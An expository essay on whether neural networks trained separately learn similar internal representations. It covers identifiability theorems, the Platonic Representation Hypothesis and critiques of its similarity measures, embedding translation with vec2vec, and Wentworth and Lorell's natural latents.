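Real training runs never produce exactly the same predictions. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that even nearly identical predictions do not guarantee nearly equivalent representations. They measured the difference between predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match. Two networks can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence between their predictions and still have representations that no linear transformation comes close to matching.

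Their construction can be illustrated by an image classifier with two-dimensional representations. The images of each class form a cluster near the direction of that class's vector, and the clusters sit around a circle. A second network has the same clusters in a different order, with each class vector moved along with its cluster. If the class vectors are long, both networks are almost certain of the right answer for every image, so their predictions barely differ. When Nielsen and colleagues increased the length of these vectors from 3 to 18 in one simulation, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. But the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear transformation relates two sets of representations, never exceeded 0.001.

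Roeder and colleagues' proof shows why this can happen. It relies on ratios of probabilities, including the probabilities of very unlikely answers. For a picture of a cat, one classifier might give "ship" a probability of one in a million and another one in a billion. The natural logarithms of these probabilities differ by 6.9, which can reflect a large difference in the representations. But both probabilities are so small that replacing one with the other hardly affects the KL divergence or the training loss. So when each input has only one correct label, two networks can both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss yet have very different representations.

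Nielsen and colleagues tested this in practice by training classifiers with two-dimensional representations on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one run, and between cars and horses in another. The two networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. This confirms that equally good networks can arrange the same classes differently. It does not show that networks with nearly identical predictions can have different representations, because the KL divergence between these two networks' predictions was about 1.1, which is not small. Two dimensions are also very few for ten classes.

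Larger networks may learn more similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 networks on an artificial task at each of several widths, from 16 to 256 neurons per layer. The wider networks agreed more closely in both their predictions and their representations. To compare predictions, they used a stricter measure based on the logarithms of the probabilities, which also takes unlikely answers into account. They proved that networks sufficiently close by this measure must have similar representations.

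### The same picture drawn in two ways

All these results about predictions concern the last layer. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examines every layer of some very small networks. Each network draws a single picture by taking a pixel's position as input and giving that pixel's colour as output. Running it on every position produces the whole picture, which is therefore a complete record of the network's behaviour. Each neuron's activations also form a picture, so one can see what that neuron contributes.

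One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose their favourites from a screen of 15 pictures and the site mutated and recombined those favourites to make new ones. After many generations, this produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues took a second network with the same architecture and random starting weights, and trained it to reproduce the skull. They used stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error. The second network's picture looks identical to the original.

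In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's neurons show an irregular patchwork, with no symmetry until the output. Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. Changing some of the bred network's weights made the skull wink or open its mouth, while changing a weight in the trained network distorted the picture in ways that had no clear meaning. They call the trained network's representation fractured, because it splits one regularity into several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because changing one thing disturbs others.

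Kumar and colleagues consider it unlikely that the trained network contains the same features in other directions, where a rotation would reveal them. Many of the trained network's neurons have fine, arbitrary patterns that look nothing like a skull. They also changed many weights at once along random directions, a test that does not depend on the choice of axes. Of the two skulls, only the bred one still varied in meaningful ways.

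The experiment shows that a network's complete input–output behaviour does not determine its internal organisation. It is weaker evidence about whether the training data and objective determine it, because the bred network had no fixed objective. Two runs of gradient descent might produce similar patchworks. It is also uncertain whether large models have the same problem. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but gave the wrong total for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. This is weak evidence that the model used separate mechanisms to count different kinds of things, and they acknowledge that such signs can fade as models grow.

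### Repeatable representations and true factors

Even if every training run produced the same representation, it might not match the factors that generated the data. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) calls a model statistically identifiable if every optimal training run produces the same representation, up to some simple transformation. The model is structurally identifiable if that representation also corresponds to latent variables in the process that generated the data. If every network trained on the animals learned u and v, the representation would be statistically identifiable, but it would still have the wrong coordinates if the true factors were hair and leg length.

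Nelson and colleagues also allow for small discrepancies. The representations f and f′ from two optimal runs are nearly identifiable if some simple transformation h, such as a rotation, makes the distance between f(x) and h(f′(x)) at most ε for essentially every input x.

This let them extend the theory to intermediate layers. Suppose that two networks have identical outputs and that the later layers of each preserve distances exactly. Any two inputs must then be equally far apart in both networks' intermediate representations, so the two sets of points have the same shape and differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a shift. If the later layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of up to 1 + L, the possible discrepancy is

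ε = cΔ√(2L + L²)

where c and Δ do not depend on the network's later layers. The bound loosens quickly. The square root is 0 when L is 0, but it is already 0.14 when L is 0.01 and 0.46 when L is 0.1. Nelson and colleagues say that L is difficult to measure in real networks, although several common training techniques should keep it low. The skull networks are compatible with the theorem, since nothing in their training required the later layers to preserve distances.

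ICA can remove most of the remaining rotation if the representation is suitably non-Gaussian. Applying it to a large network trained on microscope images of cells separated biological differences from batch effects (differences caused by laboratory conditions), and the results generalised better to new data. But to prove that the coordinates are the true factors, Nelson and colleagues have to assume that the real-world process that turns latent variables into observations also nearly preserves distances.

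### What further assumptions buy

Two other 2026 papers established stronger results of this kind. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) studied classifiers whose labels depend on latent variables through linear scores. Every optimal network encodes the relevant part of the latent variables linearly if its representation has at least as many dimensions as the labels depend on. With fewer dimensions, the best encoding is generally nonlinear. In a test with eight relevant dimensions, nonlinear encoders outperformed linear ones when the representation had two, four or six dimensions, and both were nearly perfect when it had eight or ten.

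A linear encoding can still mix the latent variables, as u and v do. Zhou and Klindt proved that, under further assumptions, each neuron must encode exactly one latent variable. The latent variables are never negative and follow exponential distributions within each class, there are exactly as many neurons as latent variables, and the neurons cannot have negative activations. Training must also favour small activations while holding their variance fixed. Suppose hair and leg length are such variables. An animal with s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 0 has v = −0.71, which a neuron without negative activations cannot represent. The mixture u is never negative, but encoding it requires larger activations than encoding s₁ alone. If s₁ and s₂ both have a mean and variance of 1, the average of s₁² is 2. The variable u also has a variance of 1, but its mean is 1.41, so the average of u² is 3.

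The other route relies on sparsity. If at most k latent variables are active at a time, and the compression that determines the labels never gives two such combinations the same result, dictionary learning (the family of methods that includes SAEs) can in principle recover every latent variable. In the earlier example, where three directions 120 degrees apart on a plane represent fur, scales and feathers, the condition holds if each animal has only one covering. If two can occur together, it fails unless negative strengths are ruled out, because fur and scales at strength 1 give the same activation as feathers at strength −1. The theorem may explain why SAEs often find interpretable features, but it does not guarantee that a trained SAE reaches the ideal solution, and SAEs trained with different seeds learn different sets of features.

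*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) addresses Gaussian latent variables, for which neither non-negativity nor ICA helps. One kind of predictive network provably recovers such variables up to a rotation, but no statistic of their distribution can determine which rotation. The method therefore chooses the rotation with the fewest connections between variables and measurements. Suppose that hair length affects three measurements of an animal and leg length affects two others, making five connections. If a rotation mixes the two lengths so that each of the resulting variables affects all five measurements, there are ten. Zheng and colleagues proved that the method recovers the true variables, up to order and sign, if no two of them affect exactly the same set of measurements and if their effects do not cancel out in certain ways.

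These theorems make it possible to recover the true factors by assuming something about the world. If u and v were the true factors and each affected all five measurements, Zheng and colleagues' condition would fail. Their method would still select hair and leg length, because that description has fewer connections. Both descriptions would fit the data equally well, so only the assumption that the world's factors have distinct effects would favor hair and leg length. That assumption may often be good, but a network trained with it cannot provide independent evidence for it.

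Interventions can provide such evidence. Shaving an animal changes its hair length but not its leg length, whereas in the other description it changes both u and v. This favours hair and leg length if we assume that shaving acts on only one underlying variable. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar limit for sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of inputs that differ in a few respects. The method can recover a text's sentiment separately from its topic if sentiment changes without topic in some pairs, but not if the two always change together.

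### Identifiable by what means?

Joshi and colleagues conclude that identifiability depends on the interactions available. If only one of two iron filings is magnetised, looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveal no difference, but a magnet does. Similarly, an investigator can distinguish two accounts of a network only with an input, measurement or intervention for which the accounts give different results. Accounts that agree on every available test form an equivalence class, and the evidence supports what they have in common.

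They contrast this with a common assumption in identifiability research, that the world has a privileged list of factors which a good representation should recover. In their view, identifiability theorems establish which relations are recoverable and leave open which entities exist. Latent variables are like coordinates, since Cartesian and polar coordinates describe the same points on a plane and neither system is the true one. Someone who believes in a privileged list can accept all the theorems and reply that the magnet revealed a difference that was already there. That is a fair reply about the filings, but it gives no reason to think that hair and leg length are more fundamental than u and v when no available test favors either pair.

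New tests can make an equivalence class smaller. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) interprets fractured representations in these terms, noting that two representations can produce the same outputs but respond differently to interventions. The two skull networks are equivalent if we compare only their finished pictures, but a researcher who can change their weights can tell them apart.

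## Do separately trained networks come to represent things alike?

Two networks can give identical outputs and still have very different internal representations, as the skull networks show. It is a separate, empirical question whether networks built by different people and trained on different data usually differ this much. Chris Olah and colleagues suggested in their 2020 essay *Zoom In* that such networks do not. They had found curve-detecting neurons in several image classifiers with different architectures, and they conjectured that similar features, connected by similar circuits, form across models and tasks. They called this the universality hypothesis and presented it as speculative, since they had compared only a few features.

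Other researchers tested whether whole layers are compatible using model stitching (unrelated to dictionary stitching). They join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and train only a simple connecting layer between them. If the hybrid performs well, a simple transformation can convert the first network's representation into a form the second can use. In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi did this with two vision networks, one trained on pictures of objects and the other on pictures of places. The hybrids worked well, especially when joined at early layers. In 2023, Dravid and colleagues found individual neurons that respond to the same patterns in a range of vision models, and named them Rosetta neurons.

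Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, reviewed this work and went further, hypothesising that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and in different modalities (kinds of input, such as images or text) are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. The training data are the shadows, and the networks supposedly recover the things that cast them. One can accept that networks converge without accepting this explanation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), for example, defends a claim about similarity between models but calls the Platonic claim unmotivated.

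### Three reasons to expect convergence

Huh and colleagues' first reason is that the more tasks a network has to do, the fewer representations will work for all of them. A network that only has to tell cats from dogs can use any of a huge number of representations, but most of those would be useless if it also had to judge distance, read signs and recognise faces.

The second reason is capacity. If there is a best representation for the usual training objectives, a small network may be unable to produce it, and two small networks may learn different approximations. Larger networks are more likely to be able to produce the best one.

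The third is a bias towards simplicity. A larger network can fit the same data in more ways, which on its own would make convergence less likely. But deep networks tend to find simple solutions even when the training objective does not reward simplicity, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this bias gets stronger as networks get larger.

None of these arguments shows that networks must converge on a single representation. If each task's answer is a weighted sum of the representation's features, for example, any invertible matrix can transform the representation, and adjusting the weights will recover the same answers, however many tasks there are. The capacity argument assumes that there is one best representation. Training can also miss a simpler solution, as in the small example of the skull that gradient descent learned to draw. Huh and colleagues also limit their claim to systems that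 have to do many things well. A network that only predicts protein structures and one that only keeps a car in its lane may have little in common.

### Why similarity might approach co-occurrence

Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised world in which convergence provably happens. The world is a sequence of discrete events, and a network sees observations of them. The network is a contrastive learner, which means that it receives two observations at a time and has to judge whether they come from nearby moments or from moments picked independently. It turns each observation into a vector and uses the dot product of the two vectors as its verdict. Training pushes the dot product towards the logarithm of the odds that the moments were close together. Up to a constant, this is

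f(a)·f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

where P(a, b) is the probability that a pair of nearby moments shows a and then b, and P(a) and P(b) are the probabilities of each on its own. The right-hand side is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b. Suppose that 10 per cent of pairs begin with snow and 2 per cent end with a sledge. If snow and sledges had nothing to do with each other, 0.2 per cent of pairs would show snow and then a sledge. If the true figure is 1 per cent, the combination is five times as common as chance would make it, and the PMI is log 5, or 1.6. Two things that occur together less often than chance have a negative PMI, so their vectors have a lower dot product.

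Now suppose that one network is trained on photographs of the events and another on sentences about them, and that observation is injective, meaning that no two events yield the same photograph or the same sentence. The photographs and sentences are then two sets of labels for the same events. Relabelling events does not change how often they occur together, so the PMI of two photographs equals the PMI of the matching sentences. Both networks end up with the same table of similarities, which Huh and colleagues call a kernel.

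This is a stronger result than linear identifiability, which allows two networks' representations to differ by any invertible matrix. If two sets of vectors have the same dot products, they can differ only by a rotation or a reflection, so all lengths and angles are the same. But a rotation can still mix hair length with leg length, so even in this ideal world convergence does not identify particular directions as the features.

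Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours. They derived one representation from how often colours appear together in small photographs, and took others from language models trained only on text. Both kinds roughly reproduced the layout of colours in human perception, with similar shades close together. The match is striking given how different the sources are, but colours are a favourable case because they form a small set whose similarities people already know.

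### Two ways to score similarity

Comparing real networks requires a measure of how alike their representations are. Huh and colleagues mainly used mutual nearest neighbours. To compare a vision network with a language network, one takes a collection of n pictures with captions and proceeds as follows:

1. Run the vision network on every picture and the language network on every caption.
2. For each picture, list the k other pictures whose vectors are closest to its own.
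3. For each caption, list the k closest captions in the same way.
4. Count how many items appear on both lists, divide by k, and average the result over the whole collection.

Suppose k is 2, the pictures nearest to a picture of a fox show a wolf and a dog, and the captions nearest to the fox's caption describe a wolf and a hen. The lists share one of two items, so the fox's score is 0.5.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs instead of only the closest ones. For each network, it subtracts the average representation from every input's representation, then makes a table of the dot products between every pair of centred representations. The score is the cosine similarity of the two networks' tables, with each table treated as one long vector. A score of 1 means the tables are the same up to scale.

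The two measures can disagree sharply. Suppose two networks each place six animals on a line in three tight pairs: fox and wolf, hen and duck, and trout and salmon. We can ignore the gaps within pairs.

| | Fox and wolf | Hen and duck | Trout and salmon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the first network | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Position in the second network | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The two networks group the animals in the same way but arrange the groups differently. Each animal has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the mutual-neighbour score for k = 1 is 1. Each table of dot products has 36 entries, of which 16 are 1 or −1 and the rest are 0, so each table has length √16 = 4. Only the four entries that compare fish with fish are non-zero in both tables. These are all 1, so the dot product of the two tables is 4 and CKA is 4/(4 × 4) = 0.25.

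Both measures stay the same when a representation is rotated, but change when it is stretched along one direction. Such a stretch is invertible, so no information is lost and the network's later layers can undo it. A low score is therefore weak evidence that two networks encode different things.

### How much alignment is there?

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on a wide range of other visual tasks represented the photographs similarly, while weak models differed from one another. They then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, with k = 10. The better a language model was at predicting text, the better it aligned with vision models. More detailed captions also improved alignment.

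The trend was clear, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, so a picture and its caption shared fewer than two of their ten nearest neighbours on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or reflects major differences.

We can at least compare the score with chance. In a collection of 1,000 items, each item has 999 possible neighbours. If two unrelated networks each pick ten of them, each of the first network's picks has a 10/999 chance of being among the second's. The networks therefore share 10 × 10/999, or about 0.1, neighbours on average, and dividing by ten gives a score of about 0.01. In general, the chance level is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours picked and n is the number of items. A score of 0.16 is about sixteen times the chance level, so the networks have something in common, but far less than a common representation would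 require.

### Why bigger networks can look more alike

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) pointed out that for other measures the chance level depends on the networks. One factor that raises it is width, the number of dimensions in a layer. CKA can also be calculated by adding up the squared covariances between every dimension of one network and every dimension of the other, then dividing by a normalizing term. In a limited sample of n inputs, even unrelated dimensions covary slightly by chance, and because the covariances are squared, positive and negative ones don't cancel. If each network has d dimensions, the sum has d² terms averaging about 1/n each, while the divisor grows only as d. The chance level therefore grows roughly as d/n.

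Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for the average CKA when the inputs of one network are paired at random with those of the other:

√(r₁ × r₂)/(n − 1)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the effective dimensions of the two layers. An effective dimension counts the directions the activations spread over, giving less weight to those with little variation. With 1,000 inputs, random pairing gives a score of 0.05 if both layers have an effective dimension of 50, and 0.2 if both have 200. The chance level for mutual neighbours is 0.01 in both cases.

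Depth also inflates similarity scores. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a vision network should match which layer of a language network, so researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Networks with 12 and 24 layers allow 288 comparisons, and doubling both depths raises that to 1,152. The highest of many chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few, so deeper networks look more alike even if they are unrelated.

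Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They keep the pictures in order, reassign the captions at random, and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. With 200 shuffles and the original score, this gives 201 numbers, and the 191st from the bottom serves as the threshold. The calibrated score is

(observed score − threshold)/(1 − threshold)

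or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. Suppose that two small networks score 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, and two large ones score 0.50 with a threshold of 0.375. The calibrated score is 0.2 for both pairs, so the apparent convergence disappears.

Something similar happened when they repeated the comparison of vision and language models on 204 pairs. After calibration, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how closely one set of vectors can be rotated onto another, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for mutual neighbours it barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. Results for video models were similar. A version of CKA that uses only small distances showed no alignment after calibration, which suggests that the networks place the same items near each other but at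 different distances.

From this, Gröger and colleagues proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods. This is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, since networks with the same geometry must have the same neighbours. All 204 pairs were also more alike than chance on global measures, but global similarity did not clearly increase with the networks' ability.

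Comparing untrained networks can show how much of the similarity comes from training, which shuffling does not. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. Similar architectures given the same text can evidently produce similar representations before any training. Among the trained models, similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input, before the model reaches an answer, and was highest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed.

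### Is global convergence ruled out?

Shi and colleagues argue that the correction may be too large. The threshold comes from the best score over all pairs of layers, so it depends on the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers that match best on the real data. If the best-matching layers have a chance level of 0.1 and other layers have a chance level of 0.4, calibration subtracts about 0.4 rather than 0.1. As models grow, this threshold can rise faster than the real score.

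They tested this on four families of language models. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correlation between model size and CKA was 0.68 before calibration and −0.85 after it. In the Pythia family, where the raw score rose faster than the threshold, it fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. When they chose the middle or last layer in advance, calibration did not reverse the trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question. The evidence is thin, though, because two of the four families had only three model sizes.

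The trends also depend on an apparently minor preprocessing choice. Huh and colleagues cut off unusually large activations before comparing networks. With this step, the correlations for the middle layers of the BLOOMZ family were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mutual neighbours. When Shi and colleagues only scaled each vector to the same length, the correlations became −1.00 and −0.92. The trend reverses for mutual neighbours as well as for CKA, so this is a problem for the Aristotelian hypothesis too.

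### Near neighbours in a larger collection

The size of the collection determines whether ten neighbours are "local". In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest to a photograph of a car may be the only other vehicles. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) therefore repeated the test with much larger collections in *Back into Plato's Cave*. For one vision model and one language model, the score with k = 10 fell from 0.135 on the original 1,024 pairs to 0.008 on 15 million. The score stayed stable only if k grew with the collection, at one neighbour for every hundred items.

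Koepke and colleagues argue that in a large collection, an item can have several good matches, each similar to it in a different way. The vision model may pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car, so their choices differ even though both are reasonable. They conclude that image and text models share broad categories but arrange the things within each category differently. On this view, the neighbourhoods that remained after Gröger and colleagues' calibration are coarse. The link between models' ability and their alignment also weakened, both in larger collections and among recent language models.

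Shi and colleagues agree that a larger collection makes the test finer, and they measured how quickly scores fall for different kinds of networks as the collection grows. When they enlarged a collection of pictures 64-fold, from 256 to 16,384, and kept k at 10, the typical score between vision and language models fell by about nine-tenths, from 0.091 to 0.0085. At the typical rates they report, two vision models would lose a little over half of their score, and two copies of the same language model trained from different random seeds would lose about 4 per cent. Koepke and colleagues had found pairs within one modality to be stable. Separately trained networks can therefore agree in fine detail, but the clearest example comes from networks that differ only in their random seed.

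### Translating between networks without a dictionary

If two networks arrange things in the same way, we should be able to match their representations by shape alone, like two unlabelled maps of the same coastline. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for text embedding models. Its method, vec2vec, learns to translate one model's vectors into another's without using pairs of vectors for the same passage.

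The translator converts vectors from both models into a common space, and from there into either model's own space. It is trained to meet four requirements. A second network, trained to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, should be unable to do so. A vector should be unchanged after going into the common space and straight back, and also after a round trip through the other model's space. Translation should also preserve the dot products between vectors. When Jha and colleagues removed the round-trip requirement, the dot-product requirement, or the second network's check on the common space, the method failed completely.

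They trained each translator on a million passages per model, with no overlap between the two sets. They then translated the vectors of new passages and checked whether each translation was closer to the target model's vector for the same passage than to its vectors for 8,191 others. For models built on different language models, this was true of 82 to 100 per cent of passages. Without translation, or with standard matching methods, the success rate was about zero. The average cosine similarity between a translation and its target reached 0.92 for the best pair, but this measure is less informative, because one of the standard methods reached 0.85 on a pair of models where it matched almost nothing correctly.

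The translated vectors also kept much of their meaning. For some pairs of models, a program that reconstructs text from vectors could use the translations alone to recover information about 80 per cent of the company emails in a sample.

This is the best evidence that separately trained networks share more than coarse neighbourhoods, because a translator that captured only broad categories could not pick out one passage among 8,192. But its scope is narrow. All the models embed text, and Jha and colleagues state their hypothesis only for networks with the same modality and objective. On medical records, which are very different from the training passages, the success rate for models with different foundations was between 1 and 60 per cent. For translations to or from CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, it ranged from 0 to 72 per cent. The method also needs a lot of data. In one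 test, it succeeded 81 per cent of the time with 50,000 vectors from the source model but only 1 per cent with 10,000.

### World models and brains

Most comparisons so far concern networks that process images or captions, which are static. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the question to world models, which predict how an environment will change when an agent acts in it. It uses mutual neighbours to investigate whether learning to make consistent predictions drives these networks towards the same internal dynamics. This would be useful because an agent's actions reveal things about the world that a collection of pictures may not.

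Researchers also compare networks with brains, by checking whether pictures that produce similar activations in a network also produce similar patterns of neural activity in a person or an animal. Huh and colleagues cite a decade of studies that found substantial alignment, which they attribute to brains and networks having to solve similar problems. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence of convergence among systems including the human brain as overwhelming, but notes that there is no consensus on what they are converging to. The brain is an attractive test case because it wasn't designed to resemble a transformer. But the same measurement problems arise. Gröger and colleagues warn that the choice of measure can change which models look most like the brain, and that fitting high-dimensional activations to brain recordings can inflate the scores.

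### Neighbourhoods, geometry or concepts

These measures test for different degrees of agreement. If two networks have the same distances between all inputs, they must also rank those distances in the same order, and if they have the same ranking, they must have the same neighbours, but neither implication holds in reverse.

Shi and colleagues proved that a difference in training objectives can by itself produce agreement on the ranking without agreement on the distances. They studied two contrastive learners in a small artificial world. One is the kind that Huh and colleagues considered, and the other uses a different training loss. Given enough data, if the first learner puts two inputs at a squared distance D, the second puts them at

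2 × (1 − e^(−D/2t))

where t is a setting of the first learner's training objective. If t is 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73. The second pair of inputs is still further apart than the first, but no longer by a factor of two. Both learners have learned the same relations and express them on different scales, which is how Gröger and colleagues account for their own findings.

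Real vision and language models differ by more than this. Shi and colleagues tried to convert the distances in one into the distances in the other, first by stretching and shifting them all equally, then by allowing any function that preserves their order. The extra freedom typically explained at most about 0.1 per cent of the mismatch. The models therefore differ in which things they represent as more alike, not just in scale.

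*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) distinguishes relations between inputs from exact distances, and argues that the relations converge globally as well as among near neighbours. According to Shi and colleagues, its evidence for global convergence comes from minimum spanning trees, which join all the inputs with the shortest possible total length of links. But such a tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the links shared by vision and language models were of this kind. The other links in the trees matched more often than expected by chance, but it is unclear whether they match better in larger models.

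None of these scores measures whether networks share individual concepts. If one network encodes an animal's hair length and leg length on separate neurons, and another encodes the rotated variables u and v, every pair of animals is equally far apart in both. The networks therefore get perfect scores for neighbours and for CKA, even though no neuron in one has a counterpart in the other. Conversely, a vision model and a language model may both have a direction for the make of a car but still produce different neighbours, because the vision model gives more weight to the pose. Rosetta neurons are more direct evidence of shared concepts because they match one neuron with another, but they cover only what some vision models have in common.

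## When must two learners of the same world share a concept?

Comparing networks shows how far existing systems agree, but not whether every good learner would have to agree with them. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has looked for conditions under which learners must agree. He described his natural abstraction hypothesis in episode 15 of AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment research. He conjectures that many different kinds of mind will converge on roughly the same abstractions, or simplified summaries, of the physical world. He also conjectures that humans mostly use these same abstractions, and that the abstractions mostly consist of information that is relevant at a distance.

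The part about distance relies on physics being local. Things directly affect only what is near them, so information about one place has to pass through everything in between to reach another, and noise destroys most of it on the way. A water bottle contains an enormous number of molecules, but little about it matters to someone across the room except its position and orientation, which six numbers can describe.

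Wentworth also argues from the way children learn words. If every picture were a grid of nine squares, each black or white, there would be 2⁹ = 512 possible pictures and 2⁵¹² ways to sort them into apples and everything else. A learner who considered them all equally likely would need to hear the right label for every picture, because knowing some labels would not help to predict the rest. There are far more possible real pictures, yet children learn "apple" from one or two examples. They must favour certain groupings before they hear the word, and the hypothesis would explain why their parents favour the same ones. Shared human biology could explain it too, so the argument shows that learners need strong preferences but not that those preferences come from the world.

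### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025) gives the hypothesis its strongest formal support. They imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. As the philosopher W. V. O. Quine emphasised, learners who make identical predictions can have very different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can still be sure that Bob's latent variable determines hers, meaning that anyone who knew the value of his could in principle work out hers.

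A latent variable mediates between two observations, X₁ and X₂, if they are independent once we know its value. It then accounts for everything the observations have in common. A latent variable is redundant if we can work out its value from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. A natural latent is a latent variable with both properties.

*A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* uses the example of a collection of tulips and sunflowers. The tulips are red and less than a metre tall, while the sunflowers are yellow and more than a metre and a half tall. Colour and height are strongly related in the collection as a whole, but unrelated among the tulips alone or the sunflowers alone, so species is a mediator. Species is also redundant, because either the colour or the height reveals it. Other latent variables have only one of these properties:

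| Latent variable | Mediates between height and colour? | Can we tell it from height alone? | Can we tell it from colour alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exact height | Yes | Yes | No |
| The label "plant", which applies to everything | No | Yes | Yes |

Exact height mediates trivially, because once we know a plant's height, learning it again can't tell us anything more about its colour.

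Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that any mediator determines anything redundant. Suppose that Bob's latent variable is a mediator, and that given one of its values, a plant is a tulip with probability p and otherwise a sunflower. Height and colour are independent given that value, so a fraction p(1 − p) of these plants would have a tulip's height and a sunflower's colour, and an equal fraction would have the reverse. But species is redundant, so height and colour never indicate different species. Both fractions must therefore be zero, so p is 0 or 1 and Bob's latent variable determines the species.

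If Alice's latent variable is natural, it is redundant, so every mediator determines it, including the one Bob uses. If Bob's latent variable is also natural, the two variables determine each other and so carry the same information.

No other kind of latent variable has this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable, since an observation mediates between itself and any other, or he could use X₂. Alice can be sure that his choice determines her latent variable only if X₁ alone determines it and X₂ alone determines it, which is the definition of redundancy. The guarantee holds in only one direction. If Bob's latent variable is exact height, it determines Alice's latent variable, species, but species does not determine exact height.

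### A coin flipped in two batches

Few things in the world are perfectly redundant, so the theorem would be of little use if its conditions had to hold exactly. An earlier result of Wentworth's, the telephone theorem, had this weakness. It states that only information that becomes perfectly conserved as it travels survives over arbitrarily long distances, and it gives no guarantee at any finite distance. A gear's speed of rotation matters to someone standing beside it, but noise would erase that information long before it reached another galaxy. Critics pointed out that the theorem therefore did not apply to most everyday concepts. *Natural Latents: The Math* introduced natural latents partly to handle approximation.

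Wentworth and Lorell consider Carol, who has a coin of unknown bias. She thinks every probability of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often (the median), then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias is a perfect mediator, because the two batches are independent once we know it. The majority in the first batch is approximately redundant, because the second batch nearly always has the same majority.

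We can measure the error in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. A batch of 1,000 flips reveals the bias to within about 0.03, so the second batch leaves substantial uncertainty about the first majority only if the bias lies between about 0.47 and 0.53. The bias falls in that range about 6 per cent of the time, and the uncertainty is then at most one bit, so the average should be about 0.06 bits (the exact figure is 0.058). By the theorem, someone who knows the bias then has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

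The majority is not a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate between the batches. If the first batch has 950 heads, we should expect about 950 in the second, but we couldn't predict this from knowing only that heads were in the majority. The bias, rounded to a reasonable precision, is a better candidate. Finer rounding makes it a better mediator but harder to recover from a single batch.

The unrounded bias isn't redundant in the strict sense, since no finite number of flips fixes all its decimal places. A weaker, "stochastic" condition requires only that once we have seen either batch, the other adds little information about the bias. In the post that accompanied *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell explain that they found this version gave less satisfying guarantees. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, they had announced a proof that whenever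 a stochastic natural latent exists, a strictly redundant one exists with comparable error, but one of its steps was invalid. In August 2026, Lorell used language models to produce a new, computer-checked proof in which the total error could grow by a factor of up to 1,771. Later work reduced the factor to 96. With that factor, a stochastic error of 0.001 bits guarantees a strict error below 0.1 bits, but a stochastic error of half a bit guarantees almost nothing.

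### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about everything else. It also requires Bob's latent variable to explain everything the two observations have in common. If he has noticed only part of the relation between height and colour, his latent variable need not determine the species. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* also points out that a latent variable is natural only relative to a dataset. If someone painted all the tulips yellow, for example, colour would no longer reveal the species.

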